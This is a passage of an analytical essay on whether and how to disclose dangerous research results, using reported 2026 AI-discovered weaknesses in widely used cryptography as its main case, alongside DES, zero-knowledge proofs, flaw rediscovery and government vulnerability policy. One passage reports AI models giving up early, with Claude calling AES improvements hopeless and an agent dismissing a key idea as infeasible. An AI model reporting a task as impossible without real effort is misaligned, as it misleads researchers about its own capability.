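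On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued a calmer joint statement, saying that recent AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported the two messages together, and many readers could not tell how worried to be. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

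The agencies' messages are consistent. Classified networks carry information that has to stay secret for decades, and replacing their cryptography takes years, so their operators may need to start at once because of an attack that nobody can yet use against an ordinary bank customer. But the agencies didn't explain this clearly, and a reader who saw only one of the statements could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

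Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call that Wednesday. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a mathematician who studies cryptography called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on social media that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

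Anthropic had published its lattice results only two days earlier, so it wasn't clear whether the warning was about them. On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

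In a short statement late that day, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. NIST did not name any weak algorithms either.

Bitcoin, whose owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures, dropped about 13% on Thursday, to its lowest price since August 2024. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributed the selling "in significant part" to the NSA's warning. By early Saturday the price was below $41,000, about half its level of November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). These figures imply that Bitcoin had already lost roughly a quarter of its value before Thursday, so the warning can't account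 for the whole decline. But Bitcoin's cryptography is harder to replace than a company's because nobody is in charge of Bitcoin, and the bank Standard Chartered halved its price forecast for 2027 partly because agreeing on an upgrade could be slow.

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models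 from helping to develop such attacks.

### Why the companies chose differently

Differences in how much people already relied on the algorithms explain much of the difference in disclosure. Publishing the HAWK attack harmed nobody because HAWK had no users. The lattice standards were already in use (Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic), so Anthropic had more reason to consult experts before publishing. The algorithms involved in December were also in use, and the companies withheld nearly everything.

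The decision to publish an attack also depends on how practical it is. AES has more users than almost any other cipher, yet Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of it. Nobody could run that attack or the one on lattices, so the papers gave criminals and spies nothing to use. Outsiders don't know how practical the December attacks are. Whitehouse said that exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that an attack might be expensive but within reach of a government.

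A replacement for the December algorithms existed, but many systems didn't yet have it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the solution was effective but difficult to get to everyone. If the companies had published their methods that week, attackers could have started using them at once, while most defenders would have needed months or years to switch. The case for publishing will get stronger as organizations finish switching, although messages recorded before then will remain exposed.

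Even withholding dates makes sense on this account. Anyone with a similar model could learn roughly how much effort to invest from Anthropic's July figures of 60 hours and $100,000. A timeline of the later discoveries could have helped a rival estimate how good a model it needed and how long to keep trying.

### What the bare warning accomplished

Defenders could act on the December warning without knowing anything about the attacks, because the remedy was to adopt the new algorithms whatever was wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Britain's deadlines call for the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said that nobody should now treat those deadlines as optional. Cryptography is much easier than biology in this respect, since scientists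 could not make an antitoxin for the new botulinum toxin just from being told that it existed.

The details would still have helped people decide what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organizations will attempt something like the effort to check computers for date errors before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Rushed changes can bring down important systems. An engineer who knew which algorithm was weak, and how weak, could fix the most exposed systems first and leave the others until there was time to test the changes.

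The warning also gave rivals some idea of where to look. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published within hours, Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms the NSA wanted removed with those it seemed willing to tolerate for a while, and concluded that a widely used group of elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that one of those curves was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people. The *Financial Times* reported that a common form of RSA was not broken, which narrowed the possibilities further. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, int08h (2026) collected these clues into a timeline but had "no idea" how serious the weakness was.

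No official source has confirmed any of these guesses, and they may all be wrong. But a foreign intelligence agency would have noticed the same clues. The overseers of the Nth Country Experiment could avoid giving clues by communicating only in writing, but the NSA had to tell operators which algorithm to remove.

The two companies separately found weaknesses within months while testing their own models, so rivals could infer that a third laboratory with a comparable model might well do the same. The statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence that others will rediscover it.

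Outsiders also couldn't check the warning. The experts Geller quoted had seen no evidence of a break, but the companies and the government were withholding any evidence there was. Both companies benefit when people think their models are extraordinarily capable, and many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it has secretly weakened cryptographic standards before. The British agency's confirmation is some evidence for the warning, since Whitehouse called the discovery valid without qualification. But his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and when asked who had made the discovery, he referred the question to the NSA.

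### Whether to keep looking

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that companies should be careful about what they publish but should not slow the research. Her reasons, given in Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, are that cryptography became strong because people kept attacking it in the open, that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries will continue if honest researchers stop. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

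int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (summarized in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA disputed this account a few days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett 2026).

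There is a reasonable case for pausing the search for new attacks. Nobody can steal or leak an attack that hasn't been found, and each discovery means more people have to keep a secret. Defenders would also get the same advice after a fifth discovery as after the first. If only a few companies have good enough models, even a one-year pause would let many organizations finish moving to safer cryptography before anyone else caught up.

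But years of warnings about quantum computers had not persuaded everyone to hurry. Whitehouse said that some people had defended delay by saying such computers might never arrive, and the discovery made that excuse much harder to use. Without the attack research, the companies would probably still be planning to finish several years from now. Goldwasser is therefore right about the first discoveries. The argument is weaker for further attacks on algorithms everyone has already decided to abandon, and stronger for attacks on the post-quantum replacements, where an unknown weakness would do the most damage.

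People also disagree about how much to tell the public. Knodel thinks that in some cases "responsible communication means waiting to communicate", and blames the alarm on journalists and commentators who would not wait for the lattice results. Waiting was good advice in November, when a full explanation was two weeks away, but it is less helpful when nobody has said how long the wait will be.

Soghoian wants to know more, including whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for its own spying. There is no public evidence that it had, but if so, an earlier disclosure would have given everyone time to migrate in an orderly way. NIST had said very little about the problem, according to Soghoian, whose understanding was that the experts who knew had sworn to keep quiet and risked losing access if they spoke. A partial remedy would be to withhold the method but publish the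 cost of an attack and the age at which intercepted data stops mattering, or a date for releasing the rest.

### A secret that lasted sixteen years

Government codebreakers and a company have kept a mathematical attack secret before. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack on such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and shaped DES to resist it. The NSA, which advised them, also knew of it. After talking to the agency, IBM kept both the attack and the reasons for its design secret.

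Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, publicly explained in 1994 why the reasons for its design had been kept secret. Publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had already rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well.

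People who used DES benefited from the secret without having to know it. Designers of other ciphers didn't know it, and some of them built ciphers that the technique could break, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. The NSA presumably considered this an advantage, at least when foreign governments used such ciphers.

Secrecy also made DES hard to trust. Outsiders could see that parts of the design had been changed without explanation, and for years many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. Those changes actually made DES stronger. But according to a 1978 Senate investigation, the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. In 1998, a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. Critics could object to the short key from the start because its length was public.

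The DES precedent is less encouraging for the December discoveries than it may seem. IBM could use its secret knowledge to strengthen DES before anyone adopted it, but the companies in 2026 found weaknesses in algorithms already in wide use and could only ask people to stop using them. Differential cryptanalysis also stayed secret for about sixteen years when only human mathematicians were looking. The new weaknesses can't be counted on to stay secret that long when two companies' models can find weaknesses independently in the same year.

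### Proving that an attack exists

Researchers can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have found an attack without publishing it. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff invented the idea in the 1980s.

A simple example of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a friend who can't tell the colors apart. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colors can always tell whether the friend swapped them, while someone who is guessing will be right only half the time and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

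The researchers first write their attack on a cipher as a computer program and publish the program's digital fingerprint, so that they can't change the attack later. They also publish a second program, the checker, which tests whether an attack solves a set of sample problems within a stated amount of work. The fingerprint determines the sample problems, so the researchers can't choose easy ones. They then run the checker on their secret attack, using software that produces a short mathematical proof of the outcome. Anyone can use the proof to verify that the checker ran correctly and that the attack passed, but nobody can work out the attack from it.

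In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers warned that a smaller future quantum computer than expected would be enough to break elliptic-curve cryptography. They had designed a more efficient attack, but kept the design secret. They published their estimates of the machine's size with a zero-knowledge proof that they had a design meeting those limits, so other scientists could check the central claim without getting instructions.

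However, the checker has to be sound. Weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited mistakes in Google's checking program to produce a proof that it had an even better design, even though it had no such design. Google corrected the mistakes, and its scientific claim still held. Outsiders could find the mistakes because the checker was public. They could not have done so if the review had been secret.

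Anthropic and OpenAI published no such proof in December. A proof would have answered the suspicion that they were exaggerating, but they would have had to specify which algorithm was weak. They could have proved only that at least one algorithm on a list was weak, but that would have alarmed everyone who used any of them. The checker also can't test an attack on full-sized problems if the attack takes too much computation to run. It could instead check a formal mathematical argument that the attack would work, but somebody would first have to write that argument in a form a computer can verify. In July, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack that their model had found in a week.

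## What abstraction, compartments and non-publication can reveal

Researchers in the six cases held back very different things, and outsiders learned something in every one of them.

| Case | Question asked | Restraint used | What was learned | What became public anyway | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret government tests | Could a small group design a nuclear bomb or build a germ factory? | Secrecy, compartments, and harmless stand-ins for germs | Both were possible | The successes, and part of the bomb report | Guard nuclear material instead of relying on secret blueprints |
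| H5N1 experiments | Could bird flu adapt to spread through the air between mammals? | Redaction, which the advisers proposed and then dropped | It could in the laboratory | Both papers | Watch for similar changes in nature, though experts disputed the value of this |
| Mirror life | Would mirror bacteria be catastrophic? | Abstraction, with no organism designed or made | Quite possibly, and for little benefit | The whole argument | Stop the research and refuse to fund it |
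| Redesigned toxins | Could they slip past DNA screening? | No toxins made, private repair first, then tiered access | Many designs slipped past, and a fix caught most of them | The overall results and much of the method | Update the screening software |
| Trials of AI help | How much does AI help novices with dangerous biology? | Harmless proxy tasks and private questions | Large gains at a computer, no clear gain in a laboratory in 2025 | Overall results, including the hardest steps | Add safeguards before releasing a model |
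| Cryptography | Can AI models find new attacks? | Anything from full publication to withholding the methods | They can, including on algorithms in use | The existence of the weaknesses, and clues to where they are | Switch to post-quantum algorithms |

In most of these cases, the answer was safer to share than the evidence behind it. Withholding the evidence hinders defenders least when they would respond the same way whatever the attack turned out to be. A bank can replace a weak algorithm without knowing what is wrong with it, and a funder can decline to support research on mirror bacteria because of a general argument. But a software maker needs examples of the toxins its product missed.

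Most of the six projects tested one kind of attack against the defenses that existed at the time, and none measured the offense-defense balance itself.

### Setting a target without a blueprint

People can answer some questions about defense without studying any attack. Suppose each person who catches a future disease infects R others when nobody takes precautions. If vaccines, cleaner air and other defenses block a fraction b of transmission, each person infects only R × (1 − b) others. The outbreak shrinks once that number is below 1, so b has to be more than 1 − 1/R. Defenses must block more than two-thirds of transmission if R is 3, and more than 90% if R is 10.

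A planner can use these targets right away. Two independent measures that each block 70% of transmission let through 30% of 30%, or 9%, which is just low enough for R = 10. Three that each block half let through 12.5%, which is low enough for R = 3 but not for R = 10. This arithmetic contains no data hazard because it doesn't require naming a pathogen.

It also can't show whether anyone could make a deadly agent with R = 10. Finding that out requires research into what is biologically possible, which is the dangerous part of the subject. But the targets can show when that research is unnecessary. If a country can afford to block 95% of transmission, it doesn't need to know whether the worst possible agent has an R of 3 or 10. The research is worth doing only if the higher target costs so much more that people would want to be sure they need it.

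Computer security researchers have long wanted general results like this. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024), one researcher called for laws that "transcend specific technologies and attacks" but still apply to real systems.

### What a failed search is worth

One working attack proves that a defense fails, and in computing the proof can be easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the discoverers of a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, can send the code to anyone who doubts it. An attack that has been designed but not tested proves less. Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so people can still argue about how many would have worked.

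Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that a defense is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show a system to be insecure but can't show an arbitrary system to be secure. A single successful attack can therefore refute the claim that a measure is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would require showing that a system is secure without it. If a government claims that mass surveillance is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, no observation can refute that claim, so the surveillance could be much easier to introduce than to end.

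A failed search is evidence that no attack exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find one. Suppose people start with a 50% estimate that an attack exists. If their search would find an existing attack 80% of the time and they find nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, they should lower it only to about 44%.

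In software, researchers can estimate how good a search is by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a contest run by DARPA, an American defense research agency, in which the finalists' AI systems together found 77% of the artificial flaws and repaired 61%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so 77% could overstate how many natural flaws the systems would find. Nobody has even a rough estimate of the share of unknown attacks that a search would find in mathematics or biology.

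Cryptographers have repeatedly overestimated how thoroughly they had searched for weaknesses. HAWK passed expert review before an AI model weakened it. Anthropic also mentions that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of the same standards effort, was eventually broken completely in an hour on a laptop.

AI models can also give up too early. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, Claude replied that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher complained that models assume the task is impossible and don't try. In the work on HAWK, one AI agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, and a second agent made it work. If the researchers had accepted the first answer in either project, they would have recorded a failed search, and the algorithm would have looked stronger than it was.

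### Mistakes that outsiders catch

Publication helps people find mistakes, including in research on secrecy. The 2017 study of how often people rediscover software flaws had gone through peer review and a further round of comments, but *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported two mistakes found after publication. The original estimate of the rediscovery rate for Android and two web browsers was 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The corrected rate for the whole dataset was 12.7%. Governments could use such figures to decide which flaws to keep for spying, so an uncorrected error in a secret version might have influenced those decisions for years.

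Compartments can also hide what other people have already done. People who report security flaws in the Linux operating system to its developers' private mailing list can't see earlier reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes maintainers sorting through duplicates and pointing people to fixes made weeks earlier.

A small group of critics can be enough to find errors in secret work. The 13-member committee that examined the government's secret bioterrorism model found serious faults. A zero-knowledge proof can convince everyone that a secret attack works, but it can't show that an analyst has correctly judged which side has the advantage, because that judgment depends on assumptions that other people need to read and challenge.

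These examples all come from open research or from secret research that partly became public. Nobody can say how much more often closed groups make mistakes, because outsiders never hear of those in research that stays secret.

### How long a secret lasts

Even a perfectly kept secret lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery. In 2017 this seemed to take years for many software flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the flaws in a RAND study remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. The risk that one would become public in its first 90 days was below 1%. But Lawfare notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about spies who find the same flaw and tell nobody.

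The Hill reported RAND's estimate as around 6% a year. At that rate, about half of a set of secrets would still be secret after 11 years, compared with one year if the rate were 50%. Many of the losses can also come early, which an average doesn't show. Herr and colleagues found that for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

AI tools seem to have sharply raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw in widely used software. Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux security, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that every day two people reported the same bug, which "never happened before". Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were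 reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. According to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, these duplicate reports often arrive on the same day.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that secrecy would protect little and proposed treating every security bug found by AI as public (quoted in Tarreau 2026, *Documentation*). If attackers have the same tools, a waiting period before disclosure mainly keeps users from learning about a danger that others already know about.

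These reports come from people searching the same famous code with similar tools, and many more people are searching than before. They don't show that a new result in mathematics or biology would become known as quickly. Controlled experiments suggest that some flaws are far easier to rediscover than others.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that their own company's AI had already discovered. They told each model which files to examine but not what was wrong. In four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95. When the models had some background on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none.

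David and Gervais (2026) got a much lower rate from a similar test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, gave three other models the right files, and let each try every flaw three times. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. All six flaws were in low-level systems code, which Simecek and colleagues had found hardest. The models may also have been weaker. The paper lists one as Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives belongs to a model from May 2025.

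In both experiments, the models were told where to look, which is a large hint. An announcement that reveals which part of a system is weak can help rivals in the same way, even if it describes no attack. The people holding a secret may also not know whether it resembles the 21 easy flaws or the 11 hard ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in their December statement that American companies were not the only ones doing AI research, so they evidently didn't expect their secret to last. A biological result may stay secret longer, but AI models could shorten that time by suggesting which experiments to try.

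A delay can still be very useful when defenders have a fix to complete. The makers of DNA screening software needed only months to repair their products, and many organizations need a few years to change their cryptography. When no one knows of a remedy, secrecy only postpones the danger, although people may use the time to look for one.

### Do today's results predict the mature balance?

The mature balance is the balance once the relevant technologies are close to fully developed, but almost all the evidence comes from much earlier. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that an early trend can later reverse.

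They ask what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. Imagine a country that builds a wall along half its border. An invader can walk around it, so extending the wall to the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful. Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws, and each side finds some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

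A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Suppose the program has 100 flaws. When each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. When each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero.

Better AI tools have the same effect as more investment, because both sides find more flaws for the same money. In this model, defense eventually wins completely. But someone who watched each side go from finding 10 flaws to finding 40 would see the attacker's supply of usable flaws grow from 9 to 24, and might wrongly conclude that AI favors attack.

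Garfinkel and Dafoe think this reversal will happen wherever four conditions hold. A fully defended point must be safe, and a defender who spends enough must be able to defend every point. Until every point is defended, the attacker must be able to find the gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at even one point and fail otherwise.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If an interceptor stops an incoming missile 90% of the time, one missile gets through on average when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires 100. To stop them all, the defender would have to fill the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drone swarms might manage it because they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

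They left attacks with pathogens to later work, but their conditions suggest that the kind of defense matters a lot. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for each pathogen may never cover them all, since nobody knows how many are possible. Air cleaning and protective equipment work against many airborne pathogens at once, so they might bring a country much closer to full coverage. That would be a reason to study general defenses first. Studying them also requires less knowledge of particular attacks.

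The software model favors the defender by assuming that no new flaws appear during the contest and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, programmers keep adding flaws, and some users never install repairs. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which favors the attacker, because the defender does better if both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws. The duplicate reports about Linux therefore weaken the case for relying on secrecy, but they are fairly encouraging for defenders who can repair flaws quickly.

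Some people doubt that the balance between attack and defense will change much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Deaths in war, as a share of population, rose and fell between 1400 and 2013 with no clear long-term trend. The balance may be stable because most attackers also have something to defend, so a new weapon both helps and threatens them.

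Those records may not measure the balance. People put valuable things online only when they expect to be able to protect them, and the number of war deaths may depend mostly on how many lives governments are willing to sacrifice. The balance has clearly shifted a lot in encryption. Teams of codebreakers read enemy messages in the Second World War, but ordinary people can now download encryption that even governments struggle to break directly. Terrorists who expect to die also have little to defend. Historical stability is weak evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody would be around to study the record of a civilization that had destroyed itself.

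More recent work gives no general answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live hacking contests and found no significant difference between attackers' success at breaking in and defenders' success at keeping them out while keeping services online. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an arms race over financial systems and concludes that the attacker's advantage in causing the worst losses grows over time.

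A contest between evenly matched agents leaves out many real defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that poorly funded organizations with old computer systems face attackers who use AI, but can't use AI defenses themselves. Whole countries could be in the same position if they couldn't afford the best models, or if another government's export rules blocked their access.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that an attack often takes several steps and that defenders can detect it at any of them. The usual argument that attackers need only one flaw is therefore also incomplete. If an attack has six steps, each with an independent 20% chance of detection, it goes unnoticed only about 26% of the time. Defenders have fewer such chances once a pathogen has been released.

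According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security also depends partly on future decisions about who can use advanced models, which research to fund and what standards to require. No experiment today can measure the results of those decisions. Researchers can say more about lasting limits, such as how much transmission a defense must block, than about which side will have better tools in 30 years.

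### When a study is worth the risk

Someone still has to decide whether to begin a particular study. An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a society has to choose between two security arrangements, such as leaving dangerous technology in many hands or giving one authority control of it. The study would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 70%. If the wrong choice would cause 100 units of harm, the better odds reduce expected harm by 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

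A leak would do 400 units of harm, but only if nobody else would have found the result, which is true in 60% of cases. The expected harm from a leak is therefore 0.6 × 400 = 240 units. Since the study's benefit is 20 units, it is worth doing if the chance of a leak is below 20 / 240, or about 8%.

Under that limit, only a few people can hold the result. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 7.7% with eight people and 8.6% with nine, so the ninth person makes the study a bad idea. Compartments help to the extent that they reduce the number of people who hold anything worth leaking.

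A study can pass this test and still be the wrong one to do. With a 5% chance of a leak, the full study is worth 20 − 12 = 8. Suppose an abstract study would raise the chance of choosing correctly only to 60% but would contain nothing dangerous. It would be worth 10, so the society should do that instead. The full study would raise the chance of choosing correctly by another ten percentage points, which is worth 10, but it would add 12 in expected harm.

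Nobody knows the value of any of these inputs. Governments can count only the leaks they discover. The share of results that others would find anyway is changing quickly in software, and in biology people can only guess at it. The calculation also considers whether others would rediscover a result but ignores when, although a leak can do great harm by giving attackers something ten years early.

The least certain input may be the improvement from 50% to 70%. Knowing it would require a record of how past decisions of this kind turned out, and no society has yet made enough of them. A study of today's technology might not improve the odds at all if the balance turns out to be different once the technology matures. Even a correct result doesn't help if the people in charge ignore or disbelieve it. If the study improved the chance of a correct choice by only 5 percentage points, the acceptable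 chance of a leak would fall to about 2%.

The two possible mistakes also lead to very different losses. If choosing too little protection caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the study would be worth far more, but a leak of the same attack could also cause a loss of 10,000. Raising both losses to 10,000 would put the acceptable chance of a leak at about 33%, which is not a cautious limit for an attack that could end civilization. That figure assumes the study would still improve the decision by 20 percentage points, and nobody has evidence for that.

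## Who should hold the results

Setting an acceptable chance of a leak is of little use until someone has chosen who will hold the results. A spy agency, a software company and a university would guard information about the same attack differently, and would face different temptations to use it. Comparing possible holders means asking whether each one can use the results to protect people, can keep them secure, will resist using the attack itself, answers to someone outside who can check its decisions, and will last as long as the danger.

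No existing institution does well on all five, partly because the strengths conflict. For example, a government that can order a whole country to replace its encryption usually also wants to read other countries' messages.

### Governments and the flaws they keep

Governments can do the most with a result, since they can pass laws, pay for vaccines and warn the public. They also tend to outlast companies and nonprofits. But many governments attack as well as defend. The United States has a formal procedure for handling that conflict in software, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret for spying and other operations.

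According to CIO Dive, US officials deciding whether to disclose a software flaw weigh four kinds of interest: defense, commerce, international partnerships, and the needs of intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The White House published the unclassified parts of the rules in November 2017 and said that the State and Commerce Departments took part alongside agencies responsible for protection. Disclosure can deprive intelligence agencies of capabilities. The government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through it, according to a statement quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

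Outsiders can check very little of this. The intelligence committees of Congress get a classified report each year, which includes the number of flaws that agencies found but exempted from review, as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains. The public gets a short appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. Those ten are encouraging because they suggest that a decision to keep a flaw isn't always final. But the appendix doesn't state how many flaws the government kept, so 39 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. It also reports that nobody knows how many of the 39 the software makers patched.

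Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If so, the government had no established procedure for the weaknesses that AI companies reported to it in 2026. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes writing the process into law, with disclosure as the default. That would at least make the agencies justify keeping a flaw secret, and a later president couldn't change the rules alone.

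A government that keeps a software flaw secret also has to stop others from obtaining it, and the NSA failed to do that. Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using, disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained top-secret NSA attack tools and began publishing them in 2016, which led to demands for more openness about how the government decides which flaws to disclose. In April 2017 the group released a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many people hadn't installed it. In May, criminal software called WannaCry used the flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, where it locked people's files and demanded payment, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

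The security researcher Willis McDonald cites WannaCry as an example of the risk in keeping such a secret. Earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone, since some organizations never install patches, but it would have given the rest much longer than two months to install them. The NSA is among the most heavily guarded institutions in the world, so a university or a start-up is unlikely to do better against the same thieves.

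The government has since set up a program meant to get flaws repaired rather than keep them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the program, Gold Eagle, as a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. Its staff check the reports, remove duplicates and pass the flaws to those who can fix them. The program should make defense faster, but it also gathers many unrepaired flaws in one place. One of the three agencies running it is the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), which includes the NSA. Companies considering joining will want to know if the department's hackers can use a flaw before the patch is ready.

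### AI companies and the officials who check them

AI companies often hold a result before anyone else knows it exists, and they employ many of the people who understand it best. They can also act quickly. After their cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models without waiting for a new law.

A company's judgment of its own discovery is harder to trust, because the company may exaggerate the danger to advertise its model or play it down so that it can sell the model. Companies can also go bankrupt or change owners, while a message intercepted today may stay sensitive for decades.

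*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal AI companies' cryptography work, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the agency was weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The sources also said that Anthropic had paused such research in October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. Barrett reported that the NSA disputes that it is slowing AI.

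Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Others in the industry and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security, according to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. Giving the government a first look at results would have some value, because the companies would no longer be the only judges of their own discoveries. But the first look would go to the agency with the most to gain from leaving a weakness unfixed. Requiring the companies to inform a purely defensive agency at the same time would make it harder to leave a weakness unfixed in secret. Requiring security clearances could do more damage than a first look, because it would exclude most foreign cryptographers, and cryptography depends on outsiders finding mistakes.

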